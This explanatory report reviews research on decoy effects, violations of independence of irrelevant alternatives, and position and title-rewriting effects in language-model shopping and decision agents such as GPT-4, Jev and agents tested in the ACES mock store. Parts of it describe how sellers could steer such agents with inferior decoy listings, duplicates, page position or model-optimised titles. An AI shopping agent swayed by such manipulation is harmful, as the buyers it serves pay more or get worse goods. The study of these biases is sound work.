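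Some of the added candidates were better than the target but lacked a valid work permit, which the job required. Psychologists call an attractive but unavailable option a phantom decoy. In people, it can push choices towards the option most like it. Valkanova and Yordanov found the same tendency in both models, though less consistently than with inferior decoys. A sold-out supplier listing the pump at $115 with delivery in four days would be a phantom decoy beside B, at $120 with delivery in five. Shops often leave sold-out products on their pages, so an agent could encounter phantom decoys even when nobody has added them deliberately.

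The researchers varied the candidates' gender, which should have been irrelevant, by replacing "their" with "his" or "her". With GPT-3.5, the decoy helped the target more when both had the same gender. Male targets gained from almost any decoy, but in two occupations a male decoy reduced a female target's chances, even though she was better qualified than the decoy. With GPT-4, sharing a gender made no difference on average. Gender did not change the effect in three occupations, and in the other three the decoy worked better when it shared the target's gender and that gender was typical for the job. Six occupations are too few to tell whether that split means anything. The GPT-3.5 result suggests that superficial likeness makes a decoy more effective, and a seller could easily create such likeness by giving two listings the same brand name or style of description.

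### The warning that did not help

Valkanova and Yordanov also gave the models a long warning that defined the decoy effect and worked through an example with three candidates for an interpreting job. It advised the models to decide on the criteria first, compare candidates in pairs, ignore anyone whom another candidate beats on every criterion, and take their time. On average, the warning did not significantly change the effect in either model. With GPT-4, it reduced or reversed the effect for house cleaners and social psychologists and slightly increased it for other occupations.

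This is weak evidence that warnings can't work. The models had to reply with one letter, so they could not write out the pairwise comparisons the warning recommended. Valkanova and Yordanov did not test prompts that ask a model to reason step by step before it answers. An agent that writes out its comparisons might explicitly discard C, but it might also cite B's advantage over C as a reason to choose B, as Simonson's students did.

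### From candidates to suppliers

Much of the design carries over to procurement, where an agent may also have to choose one of a few options described by the same attributes. Valkanova and Yordanov list several ways in which inferior candidates could reach a recruiter's model, and each has a counterpart among suppliers. A search can return too many records, an old CV can remain in the database beside the current one, or an applicant could deliberately submit a second, worse CV. The last is easier for a seller, because listing a second product that is poor value is ordinary trade, while submitting a fake CV is fraud.

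The tie between the candidates is harder to apply to procurement. An employer who values both skills equally loses nothing if a decoy shifts the choice from one nurse with nine years' experience to another, but the workshop owner may care a lot whether the pump costs $100 or $120. A decoy harms a buyer only if it outweighs a real difference between the offers, and the hiring experiment does not measure how large a difference it can outweigh. A better test for procurement would lower A's price in steps, to $95 and then $90, and record the price at which the agent stops choosing B.

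Real quotes also contain warranties, delivery terms and references. With so many attributes, an added offer is rarely worse than the target on all of them, and a model may have to search for the comparison that makes the added offer a decoy.

### Tests with products

An earlier experiment did use purchases. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) asked language models to choose a frying pan, phone, car or property from options described by price and quality rating. They were testing how training affects the models' choices. A base model has only learned to predict text. Developers then usually fine-tune it on examples of instructions and good answers (instruction tuning), and often on human ratings of its answers as well.

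The table shows how many percentage points the target's share changed when the researchers added a decoy.

| Model | Training after the base stage | Target is the dearer product | Target is the cheaper product |
|---|---|---|---|
| DaVinci (GPT-3) | None | −15 | −17 |
| DaVinci-002 | Instructions | −13 | −8 |
| DaVinci-003 | Instructions and human feedback | −2 | +8 |
| T5 | None | +2 | −15 |
| Flan-T5 | Instructions | −18 | +20 |
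| Mistral | None | +3 | −5 |
| Mistral-Instruct | Instructions | +24 | −3 |
| GPT-4 | Instructions and human feedback | +38 | +5 |

GPT-4's 38-point gain for the more expensive product is about four times the average gain among students tested in 1982, and a seller would care most about this case. GPT-4 had sometimes declined to choose, so the researchers first showed it an unrelated example choice, such as between a white and a black shirt. DaVinci-003 showed almost no decoy effect when given the same kind of example.

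Itzhak and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning introduces or amplifies biases. Their data support this less well for decoys than for the other two biases they tested, a preference for outcomes that are certain and a tendency to accept believable conclusions. They report that DaVinci almost always chose the last option on the list. That tendency alone would lower the target's result by 17 points, almost exactly the drop shown in the table. The rise from DaVinci to DaVinci-003 may therefore be due more to the weakening of this tendency than to a stronger decoy effect.

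Flan-T5 chose the target, the more expensive product, nearly every time even without a decoy, so its share could hardly rise. When the researchers added an even more expensive decoy, the model sometimes chose the decoy instead. Only three of the eight scores for the fine-tuned models other than GPT-4 are positive.

Xie, Huang and Busemeyer (2025), in *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models*, tested several GPT models for attraction, compromise, similarity and repulsion effects. They found all four, although the decoy positions that produced them differed somewhat from those that do so in people. Context also affected the models when they only made suggestions or listed pros and cons, as a shopping assistant would. Their one-page summary contains no effect sizes, so it can't show whether a seller could profit from these effects.

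A larger test found no attraction effect in a language model. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built "digital twins" by giving a language model one person's answers to more than 500 questions and asking it to respond as that person. They gave 501 people and their twins the same choices between printers, televisions or telephone plans invented for the study. The people showed a significant attraction effect, but the twins did not, and their estimated effect was in the opposite direction. The people showed no compromise effect overall, though the more attentive among them did. Making an option the middle one reduced its share among the twins.

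Because the products were new, this result could mean that earlier models had merely recognised a famous experiment. But the twins chose the target far more often than the people did, with or without a decoy, so there may have been little room for an increase, as with Flan-T5. The model also had to predict what somebody else would choose, rather than choose well for them.

In *Bias Beware*, Filandrianos, Dimitriou and colleagues (2025) report results for a "decoy effect", but they tested menu framing, not decoys in this sense. They asked models to recommend products from fixed lists of coffee machines, cameras and books. For each bias, they had another model rewrite one product's description to suggest that bias, and they added no inferior product to the list. The decoy wording made some models recommend a camera more often and others less often.

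The classic tests used models that are now old. Valkanova and Yordanov tested a version of GPT-4 from November 2023, and Itzhak and colleagues tested one from March of that year. No published study appears to have run the classic decoy test on a 2026 model making purchases. Some of the closest work tests something other than a shopping agent, such as the decision model Jev in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026). Other work keeps the options fixed. For example, *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) reports that models were on average more than twice as likely to choose a premium product when the prompt presented the purchase as a pleasure instead of a practical need. Newer models evidently still respond to the context of a purchase, but it is an open question whether adding an inferior offer still changes their choices. The results from 2023 and 2024 are a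 reason to test this, but they can't be used to estimate what a current agent would do.

### Where the effect could come from

Explanations of the decoy effect in humans, such as range and salience, describe how a decoy changes a comparison. For a language model, there is also the question of how it came to compare options that way.

Models may show the decoy effect because they imitate people. They learn from text that people wrote, including reviews, shopping advice and many accounts of the decoy effect. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, show how readily models copy reported behaviour. They told GPT-4o and Qwen, an open model from China, that two invented currencies, the Tenit and the Tana, had equal value and that people preferred 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas. This preference isn't evidence that people like Tenits more, since 28 is more than 26. The models still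 leaned towards sure payments in Tenits.

In another of their studies, the models read summaries of research on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. After a summary that reported strong loss aversion, GPT-4o gave losses 1.79 times the weight of gains. After one that reported almost none, the figure was 1.04, compared with 1.09 without any summary. The models copied the behaviour even though the research described it as a bias, which is less surprising given that Yechiam and Tarabeih had told them to answer using only the information provided. The experiments tested text in the prompt, so they can only suggest what text in the training data might do. The hiring warning may have failed for a similar reason. It described in detail what a biased recruiter would choose, and the model might have taken that as an example to copy.

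Instruction tuning is another possible source, since it trains models on answers that people wrote or approved. To test this, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, fine-tuned two base models, OLMo and T5, on each other's instruction data as well as their own, and scored the resulting models on 32 biases. Models that shared a base had more similar biases than models that shared instruction data, and the same was true of versions of Llama 2 and Mistral fine-tuned by others. The clusters were not sharply separated, though. On a scale where 1 means perfectly distinct clusters, grouping the OLMo and T5 models by base scored about 0.10 and grouping them by instruction data about 0.03. The 32 biases also do not include the decoy effect, so the study makes the base model a more likely source of that effect but does not establish it.

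Another possible explanation is that the model compares the candidates as it answers. It processes them all together, so it can use the fact that one beats another to break a tie. Valkanova and Yordanov's map of decoy positions fits this well. To favour the target in one part of the map and the competitor in another, a model has to work out from the given values which candidate beats which. A memorised rule such as "decoys help the more expensive option" would not be enough. Comparison is still compatible with imitation, since a model could work out that B beats C and then favour B because people in its training text tend to do so.

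Separating these explanations would take several experiments. To test instruction tuning, researchers could repeat the swap with decoy menus, read every model's answers in the same way, and use options that each model chooses about equally often without a decoy. That would avoid the problems with DaVinci and Flan-T5.

Decoys rarely work on people when options are described in words or pictures instead of numbers, so researchers could use such descriptions to test whether a model is imitating people. A model that copies people should show little effect, while one that favours any option that beats another should still respond, as long as the description makes clear which is worse. Researchers could also train two small models on the same text, with discussions of decoys removed from one copy, although that copy would still include all the ordinary choices people describe without naming the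 effect.

Scoring each offer in a separate request cannot show whether the effect comes from comparison within the prompt, because removing the decoy from view would remove the effect under any explanation. A more informative experiment would use a model whose internal workings researchers can inspect. Such models use a mechanism called attention, which lets the processing of one part of a text draw on other parts. Researchers could leave C on the menu but block information from passing from C's description to B's. If B then lost its extra share, the effect would depend on that direct comparison. If B kept it, the decoy must be acting in another way, for instance by changing how much weight the model gives to price when it reads the whole menu.

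## A decision model tested with added options

The recruiter study had to estimate GPT-4's probabilities by counting its answers. Jev, a model that the start-up TypeSafe AI released on 15 September 2026, gives probabilities directly and writes no text. A program sends it information, a question and a list of options, and Jev returns a probability for each option. Understanding AI's *Understanding Jev, the new model everyone is talking about* (2026) uses the example of a blog comment that may be spam. Jev might return 0.98 for "yes" and 0.02 for "no", and the blog's software can act on any comment whose probability of being spam is above, say, 0.8.

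TypeSafe's founder, Almeida (2026), reports in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* that Jev costs $0.042 per million input tokens and responds in 70 to 500 milliseconds. This price and speed make it suitable for sorting long lists. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), the job marketplace Jack & Jill uses Jev to score 6,000 candidates per vacancy and passes the top 2,000 to a second model. A procurement system could shorten a list of suppliers in the same way.

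Whether one supplier could affect another's result depends on how the program asks about them. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* describes three types of question. A Choice question selects from a list, a Score question rates something against a rubric, and a "Noul" question returns the probability that a statement is true. Jev evaluates each question in isolation, so an added supplier should affect the others' results only if it appears in the same Choice question.

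### Telling a shift from noise

In October 2026, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju published *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, which tests whether Choice questions satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). They pre-registered the study, fixing their hypotheses, materials and analysis code before taking any measurements. They made 299,463 calls to Jev.

Jev was tested on classifying text rather than on shopping. It had to sort 1,000 messages from bank customers into 77 categories, 1,000 other requests into 150 categories, and, as a control, 500 news stories into four topics. For each text, the researchers took the right label and its rival, the wrong label that Jev had rated most likely in a trial run. If a customer writes that a new card has not arrived, the right label might be "card arrival" and the rival "card delivery estimate". Jev first chose between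 these two, then chose again with one of five kinds of label added.

The researchers measured the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the right label's probability to the rival's. Under IIA, adding a label does not change the log-odds. But Jev often gives slightly different probabilities for identical calls, so the measured log-odds can change even if the added label has no effect.

To correct for this, Rajput and colleagues ran every menu twice. If ΔL is the change in log-odds after adding a label, and n₂ and n₃ are the differences between the two runs of the two-label and three-label menus, they calculated

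ΔL² − (n₂² + n₃²) / 2.

If each measurement is the true value plus independent noise, the squared difference between two runs averages twice the noise variance. Half the sum of the two squares therefore equals, on average, what noise adds to ΔL². Averaging the corrected figure over many texts and taking the square root gives the typical size of the real shift. Without the correction, a real shift of 0.20 with noise of 0.15 would look like 0.25.

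They applied this to the 647 texts, about a quarter of the total, for which Jev had given both labels at least a 5% chance. The table leaves out the news stories. Its second column gives the typical shift for the two main tasks, and its third gives the average shift across both, with the added label last in the list.

| Added label | Typical shift, in either direction | Average shift towards the right label | Probability the added label received (bank messages) |
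|---|---|---|---|
| From another subject | 0.20–0.23 | +0.05 | 0.1% |
| Random, from the same set | 0.20–0.21 | +0.03 | 0.1% |
| Similar to the right label | 0.26–0.31 | +0.01 | 1.0% |
| Similar to the rival | 0.24–0.32 | +0.10 | 1.3% |
| Paraphrase of the rival | 0.43–0.52 | +0.36 | 10.4% |

If Jev starts evenly split between two labels, a shift of 0.20 makes the split 55 to 45, and a shift of 0.52 makes it 63 to 37. All ten shifts were statistically significant and 1.2 to 3 times the size of the noise. Even a news topic that was obviously irrelevant to a bank customer changed the odds.

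These shifts rarely changed the answer. Across all the bank messages, Jev's top choice changed in 5–6% of cases after the researchers added one of the first four kinds of label and in about 15% after they added a paraphrase. It changed in 1% of cases when they repeated the call unchanged.

### Similar labels take from each other

When a label similar to the rival joined the list, the odds moved towards the right label by 0.10 on average, enough to turn an even split into 52.5 to 47.5. The new label took probability mainly from the rival, which is a similarity effect. An attraction effect would have helped the rival.

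By the same logic, a label similar to the right one should have hurt the right one, but it had no detectable effect. This may be partly because adding any label slightly favoured the right one. Labels from other subjects and random labels did so by 0.03 to 0.05. After subtracting about 0.04 for this general effect, a label similar to the rival hurts the rival by about 0.06, and a label similar to the right one hurts the right one by about 0.03. These figures are rough because each average is uncertain by about 0.025 either way, and Rajput and colleagues treat the general effect as exploratory.

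The order of the list complicates the interpretation. When the added label came first, it moved the odds towards the right label whether it was similar to the rival (by 0.18) or to the right label (by 0.10). The second result alone looks like attraction, so an experimenter who always put the added label first and tested only labels similar to the right one could easily have reported a decoy effect.

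The effect also varied a lot from text to text. A label similar to the rival typically moved the odds by 0.24 to 0.32, but the average movement towards the right label was only 0.10, so in many texts the odds probably moved the other way. Knowing the average would not help a seller much on any one menu. Trial and error might, because calls to Jev are cheap. The four main experiments used 284,463 calls and cost $6.79 in total.

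### A second name for the same answer

The paraphrase test addresses an objection to IIA that the economist Gérard Debreu raised in 1960 and that transport researchers illustrate with buses. Suppose half of commuters drive and half take a red bus. If the bus company paints some of its buses blue, IIA requires drivers and red-bus passengers to remain equal in number. If passengers then use the two colours equally, each option gets a third of commuters, so the share who drive falls from a half to a third just because some buses were repainted. It would be more sensible for half of commuters to keep driving and for the red and blue buses to get a quarter each. Tversky's model of elimination by aspects, in which people discard options that lack some feature they want, predicts this split.

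A paraphrase of the rival label is like a blue bus. The table compares the two predictions with Jev's average probabilities.

| | Right label | Rival | Paraphrase of the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adding the paraphrase | 65.6% | 34.4% | – |
| Predicted by IIA | 48.8% | 25.6% | 25.6% |
| Predicted by elimination by aspects | 65.6% | 17.2% | 17.2% |
| Measured | 64.0% | 23.6% | 12.4% |

Jev came close to the second prediction for the right label, which lost less than two points. But it did not treat the two wordings as equivalent, since it gave the paraphrase only about a third of their combined share. Neither model passed the test the researchers set in advance.

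If offers behaved like these labels, a supplier would gain little by listing the same pump twice under different names. Its combined share would rise by a point or two, but the duplicate could make it lose the sale if the agent picks the offer with the highest probability. For example, a supplier leading 52 to 48 that lost a third of its share to its own duplicate would trail 35 to 48.

### Longer menus

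Rajput and colleagues also lengthened the list in steps, from two labels to 255, the most that Jev accepts. They kept the correct label and its rival in the first two positions, so a change in their order or placement cannot explain the growth reported below.

When the added options were labels from unrelated subjects, the typical shift in the log-odds between the original two options grew from 0.26 on a list of four to 0.53 on a list of 16 and 1.02 on a list of 255. A shift of 1.02 turns an even split into 73 to 27. When the list included the task's own labels before adding unrelated ones, the shift at 255 was 0.80. ChatGPT's product lists, with about four cards each, are at the short end of this range, but a procurement system that compares every quote at once could have a much longer list.

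Adding only unrelated labels did more harm. On the longest list, these labels together received only 6.8% of the probability, but they moved the odds against the right label by 0.31 on average and cut Jev's accuracy from 85% to 81%. Including the task's own labels limited the loss in accuracy to about 1.5 points.

Added options also shifted the scores of a second model of the same type, but in a different direction. *Rigel-Ladon* (Khan, Tiwari and R, 2026) tested Laya, a small open model, on lists of two to 35 options in which each longer list contained the shorter ones. Each doubling of the list shifted the gap between Laya's raw scores for the right answer and a fixed rival by 0.24 to 2.07 in favour of the right answer. Laya still became less accurate as the list grew, because the right answer had more rivals to outscore. Another language model wrote and labelled the test messages, so the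 exact figures may not carry over to real ones.

Laya's design also shows one way options can affect each other. Laya scores a marker beside each option, and its last layers let the representation of one option draw on those of the others. Tang and Zheng (2026) point out in *Typed Decision Models* that TypeSafe has not published Jev's architecture, so nobody outside the company can check whether Jev works the same way. But Jev's behaviour suggests that it reads the options together. If it scored each label alone, as a logit model does, an added label could not change the ratio between the other two.

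Longer lists also make order matter more in models of this type, according to *Consider, Then Choose* (2026), although Jev showed almost no preference for the first of two labels.

### The price of separate questions

A buyer can avoid the problem by asking about each option separately, which Rajput and colleagues tested with Noul questions. A program asks whether "card arrival" fits a message, then whether "card delivery estimate" fits, and so on, instead of asking which label fits. With these questions, adding labels up to a total of 128 moved the ratio between the original two by less than 0.02. Sending the questions together or one at a time made no real difference.

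Choosing the label with the highest "yes" probability gave the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often than asking a Choice question. The gap was much wider on lists of 128, with 69% accuracy against 85% for the Choice question. Ties explain little of this, since two labels shared the top probability in only 3.9% of calls.

A likelier reason is that several labels can fit when a model considers each alone. A complaint about a missing card is about its arrival and, in a sense, about the delivery estimate too. A model that sees both labels can compare them and choose the better fit. If so, the same ability that helps Jev separate relevant labels also makes it sensitive to irrelevant ones, and a buyer who removes that sensitivity makes Jev somewhat worse at separating relevant labels.

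Which question format works better also depends on what the buyer needs. Tang and Zheng cite a study that used Jev to simulate how a population would answer. In that study, separate yes/no questions gave probabilities that matched the actual frequencies much more closely than those from Choice. Separate scores therefore suit a firm that wants to compare suppliers across different tenders, while a Choice question may be better for picking one winner from a fixed list.

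The researchers ran two other models for comparison. Kev-4B scores each label independently and then scales the scores to sum to one. Qwen3.5-4B-Base is an ordinary language model. The researchers put all the labels in its prompt and read off the probability it assigned to each label's name.

| Model | Typical shift from one added label | Accuracy with 2 labels | Accuracy with 255, all added ones unrelated | Accuracy with 255, including the rest of the set |
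|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-4B | 0.01–0.03 | 75% | 58% | 59% |
| Jev | 0.20–0.52 | 73% | 63% | 68% |
| Qwen3.5-4B-Base | 0.70–1.10 | 55% | 50% | 51% |

Kev-4B almost satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), as its design requires, but it lost the most accuracy as the list of labels grew. Each extra label is another chance for a wrong label to outscore the right one. Its small lead with two labels means little, because the comparison used only texts on which Jev had been unsure.

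IIA also causes a problem for Kev-4B, which behaves much like the commuters in the bus example. If the right label and a rival start with equal shares, adding a paraphrase of the rival raises the combined share of the two wrong wordings to about 64%. A buyer that spread its orders in proportion to such scores would reward suppliers for posting duplicates.

Qwen works most like consumer shopping agents because it reads the whole menu as text. Adding one label shifted its odds far more than it shifted Jev's. But Qwen is a small base model with no training in following instructions, and it did little better than chance when choosing between two labels, so its large shifts are weak evidence of how a current shopping agent would respond.

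### Labels are not offers

Unlike the decoys in the recruiter experiment, none of the five added labels was plainly worse than another option. Labels such as "card arrival" and "card delivery estimate" had no prices or quality ratings to compare, and each text had one right answer regardless of taste. A label similar to the rival is more like a near-copy of supplier B's offer, which would mostly take customers from B.

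The result is therefore compatible with an attraction effect among job candidates. A model could assign less probability to an option when a similar one is added and still favour an option that plainly beats another. Rajput and colleagues list tests of inferior options, middle options and regularity as future work.

Real offers would also differ from these labels because most of their information would be in a description. When the researchers gave the options names like "Option 37" and moved the label text into the description, the shifts were at least as large as before. The effect therefore does not depend on names alone, but names may cause a separate problem. *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (2026) reports that Jev and two similar models tend to follow an option's name over its definition. They might then favor a listing called "Express pump" even if its description gives a delivery time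 of 10 days.

The study covers only version 1.13.0 of Jev, and TypeSafe AI's *Jev* has since announced version 1.14.0, with small improvements to most things. Either version would be easy to test on the three pump suppliers. A program could give Jev the prices and delivery times with and without supplier C, in every order, and read B's probability directly, which would test regularity as well as IIA. At the study's average cost per call, a thousand calls would cost less than three cents.

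## The ACES mock store: position on the page and edited descriptions

A shopping agent that uses a browser sees offers laid out on a page, and the layout alone may affect which one it buys. To measure this, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built ACES, a mock online shop described in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* Its page shows eight products of one kind, such as staplers or toilet paper, in two rows of four. The agent gets a screenshot, explains its reasoning and puts one product in the cart. The standard prompt says the customer has no particular requirements, so the agent should pick what would suit a typical person.

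Between trials, the researchers shuffle the positions and randomly change each product's price, rating and number of reviews. They also randomly mark one to four products "Sponsored", one of the others "Overall Pick", and another with a notice that only a few are left. Because positions are random, if a product sells better in the top row, the row must be the reason. Every trial shows eight products, so ACES measures the effect of menu framing, not of adding a decoy.

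### Missing the better offer

The researchers first checked whether agents recognise an offer that is better by any standard. They made all eight products identical except that one was slightly cheaper or slightly better rated. This matters for decoys because they depend on the buyer noticing that they are inferior. The table shows how often each model failed to choose the best product. An agent choosing at random would fail 87.5% of the time.

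| Model | One product 1% cheaper | One product 10% cheaper | One product rated 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63.7% | 32.5% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 21.0% | 1.2% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 6.8% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.3% | 1.2% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Newer models were better at detecting a lower price, but not always at detecting a higher rating. Claude Sonnet 4 missed the higher rating far more often than its predecessor did. In the pump example, supplier C charges 8% more than B and delivers a day later, so most of these models would probably identify C as the worse offer.

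The agents' explanations suggest several kinds of failure. Some agents described all eight products as identical. Others named the best product but bought another without saying why. Still others gave a reason, such as preferring the "standard" price or suspecting that the lower price was a display error.

Distrusting a low price is a mistake in the ACES test, but it can protect a buyer elsewhere. Search Engine Journal's *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* describes a November 2026 test in which nine current models shopped for Christmas presents. One of the ten listings was an obvious fake, with a perfect rating from tens of thousands of reviews and a price a fifth to a quarter of the usual one. An agent that always takes the offer that looks best on paper would pass the ACES test but buy this fake every time. Claude Opus never bought it, GPT-6.1 Sol bought it in 22% of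 trials, and Claude Haiku bought it in 60%.

In ACES, all the facts are on the screen. Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University made eight models request each fact about some coffee products before choosing, according to Market Business News' *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices*. With a vague goal, the models chose the lowest price per unit of weight in 89% of sessions when requests were free, but in only 29% when each request had a simulated cost of $10. They often didn't ask for the package weight. When the goal specified the lowest price per unit of weight, they found it in 83% of sessions despite the cost. An agent that doesn't look up an attribute can't notice that one offer is worse on it, so a decoy may work only if the agent looks up the attributes that make the decoy inferior.

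### What a place on the page is worth

The researchers fitted a logit model to estimate what drives the choices. Each product's score depends on its row, column, tags, price, rating and number of reviews, plus a constant for the product itself. For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row adds 1.224 to the score, which multiplies the odds by exp(1.224), or about 3.4. Given two identical products in the same column, Claude would choose the upper one 3.4 times as often as the lower one, a split of 77 to 23. The ratio is 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

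A product's column also affects the models' choices. The next table shows how often each model would choose each position if all eight products were identical, based on the fitted coefficients. A neutral agent would choose each position 12.5% of the time.

| Model | Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top | 11% | 27% | 23% | 15% |
| | Bottom | 3% | 8% | 7% | 5% |
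| GPT-4.1 | Top | 37% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| | Bottom | 13% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top | 13% | 8% | 20% | 17% |
| | Bottom | 9% | 6% | 14% | 12% |

GPT-4.1 selects products in the top left corner far more often than products anywhere else on the page, while Claude selects them slightly less often than average. Columbia Business School's summary is that GPT-4.1 favours the left, Claude the centre and Gemini the right. A shop that ranks products for human readers therefore gives different sellers an advantage depending on which agent visits.

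An added offer can also change the agent's choice by shifting other products on the page, even if the agent doesn't compare them with it. If a seller's extra listing appears early on the page, every later product moves along one place, and the last product in the top row drops to the start of the second. On these figures, that product's share would fall from 15% to 3% with Claude but would hardly change with GPT-4.1.

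The table compares the row effect with the effects of price, ratings and tags. It starts with a product that an agent chooses 10% of the time and shows how often the agent would choose it after one change, with everything else constant.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves from the bottom to the top row | 27% | 24% | 14% |
| Gains the "Overall Pick" tag | 24% | 20% | 43% |
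| Rating rises by 0.1 | 15% | 20% | 16% |
| Number of reviews doubles | 13% | 16% | 14% |
| Price falls by 10% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Gains the "Sponsored" tag | 9% | 8% | 8% |
| Gains the "only a few left" notice | 9% | 9% | 7% |

The scarcity notice had no clear effect on Claude or GPT-4.1. The "Sponsored" tag made all three agents less likely to choose a product, but advertising can still help because it usually brings a better position. If an advertisement moves a product to the top row, Claude's odds of choosing it roughly triple, even after the penalty for the tag.

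A seller whose product moved from the bottom row to the top could charge 113% more without Claude becoming less likely to choose it. The equivalent figures are 91% for GPT-4.1 and 17% for Gemini. The first two extrapolate beyond most of the data, since about 95% of the randomised prices lay between 56% and 180% of the original. Real shops tend to put popular products first, so an agent has some reason to trust the order, but even half the effect would be far more than that could plausibly justify.

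These estimates can't show whether the agents respond to decoys, because the logit model assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) and has no term for the effect of a dominated neighbouring product.

### A text list and an instruction to ignore position

To test whether position mattered only because agents misread screenshots or looked mainly at the top, the researchers gave the same models the eight products as a text list of structured data, much as a shop might send them directly to an agent. Position still affected the choices. Claude was 7.5 times as likely to choose a product in first place as the same product in last place, and GPT-4.1 was 2.9 times as likely. Gemini favored third place, where it was twice as likely to choose a product as in last place. The "Overall Pick" and "Sponsored" labels also kept their effects because the data included them as fields, so structured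 data protects a buyer from these labels only if the platform leaves them out.

The researchers then told the agents not to let position influence them. For GPT-4.1, the odds in favour of the top row fell only from 2.9 to 2.7, a change that could be due to chance. For Gemini, they fell from 1.9 to 1.5, but its bias towards the third column grew. Allouah and colleagues report no significant change for Claude either, but its odds fell from 3.5 to 2.8, a drop of more than three standard errors by their own figures. The instruction seems to have slightly reduced the bias towards the top row in Gemini and Claude, but all three models still favoured it.

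Adding a sentence that said the user was price sensitive had a much larger effect. All three models became at least three times as sensitive to price, and the "Overall Pick" tag lost nearly all its value for Claude and GPT-4.1. The top row still attracted both models, but its price-equivalent fell from about 105% to 11% for Claude and from 97% to 7% for GPT-4.1. For a $100 pump, a place in the top row had offset a price increase to about $200, but now offset an increase to $111 at most. Gemini now slightly preferred the bottom row. Telling the agent what matters to the buyer appears to help more than telling it what to ignore, at least when price is what matters.

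### Updates that reshuffle the shelf

These experiments took place in August and September 2025. Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues later presented a poster on the project covering newer models, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. The "Sponsored" tag still reduced a product's chances of being chosen, and the platform's endorsement still raised them. Position effects also persisted and still differed between models. The newer models failed less often on tests with one clearly best product. The poster gives the direction of the effects but not their size, so it doesn't show whether a good position became less valuable.

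The clearest reversal happened earlier, when Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the finished version. The preview had slightly avoided the top row, while the finished version favoured it by 1.8 to 1. After the switch, a Fitbit watch's share fell by 25 percentage points and the most popular desk lamp changed, although no seller had changed anything. Between August and September, the finished version's odds in favour of the top row rose from 1.4 to 1.9 even though its name stayed the same, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 changed little.

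Current models also disagree about which product to choose when the products' positions are fixed. Search Engine Journal's *3 AI Models Shopped Shopify's Catalog* (November 2026) reports a test that gave three Claude models the same lists of 20 products and no information about the shopper beyond the search words. In six searches, the three models never all favoured the same product. Opus 5 chose one medium-roast coffee in 48 of 50 attempts, calling it the safest choice for someone with no stated preference, while Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 favoured the dark roast with the most reviews. A model's choice can therefore be very consistent across attempts and still differ from another model's.

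### Rewritten product titles

Sellers usually can't choose their position, but they can rewrite their listings. To test the effect of this, the ACES researchers ran 200 trials in each product category and recorded what the buying agent chose. They then picked one product at random from those that had sold at least once and asked GPT-4.1 to act for its seller. The model received a screenshot of the shop, the product's features and the competitors' sales, and was told not to invent features. The researchers replaced the product's title with GPT-4.1's suggestion and repeated the same 200 arrangements.

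The new titles raised the product's share by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the change was not statistically significant in three quarters of the combinations of category and buying agent. In the rest it was often very large, with a gain of 15 points for one brand of toilet paper with Claude and 24 points for an iPhone cover with Gemini.

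In one example, a mouse pad's old title began with the vague phrase "Leather Desk Pad Protector" and mentioned only later that the pad was non-slip and waterproof. The new title moved those features forward, specified PU leather and added the word "Large". With GPT-4.1, it raised the pad's share by 21.8 points, mostly taken from Amazon Basics and two other brands. The gain was 5.3 points with Claude and 2.0 points with Gemini, though the Gemini gain could be chance.

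Such an edit can be honest, and some of the gain may reflect useful information that the old title had obscured. The experiment doesn't measure whether the buyer got a better mouse pad. It also tested only one suggestion from one seller. A seller with access to the buying model could try hundreds of titles and keep the best, which should produce larger gains. If every seller did so, some of those gains would cancel out. Even so, a few points from one edit compares well with the point or two that decoys seem to shift among human shoppers, and the seller doesn't need an extra listing.

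### Where position mattered less

Other experiments have found much weaker position effects. Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, asked 12 models to recommend one of five hotels, each described on a short text card. They randomised the order of the hotels as well as the price, rating, reviews and other details, and showed each model 3,024 of these five-hotel menus in its main test. They fixed the design and analysis in advance, and disclose that two of the three authors work for a travel company.

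The models chose the second hotel on the list 2.1 percentage points less often than the first, and the fifth 3.7 points less often than the first. Raising a hotel's rating from 3.9 to 4.7 made the models choose it 31.6 points more often. Baig and colleagues calculate that first place is worth about $12 a night, for hotels that cost $189 on average.

Even this small figure is too high for most of the models. Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured the first hotel by about 26 points, while most of the others were nearly neutral. The average advantage of first place across all 12 models was only 2.9 points, and Gemini 2.0 Flash alone accounts for about 2.2 of those. The other 11 models therefore averaged less than one point, worth perhaps $3 a night.

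List position appeared in at most 0.7% of the models' stated reasons. The hotel's brand appeared in up to 55% of one model's reasons, but belonging to a chain hardly affected the models' choices. An owner who reads an agent's justification before approving a purchase would therefore learn little about whether list order had decided the choice.

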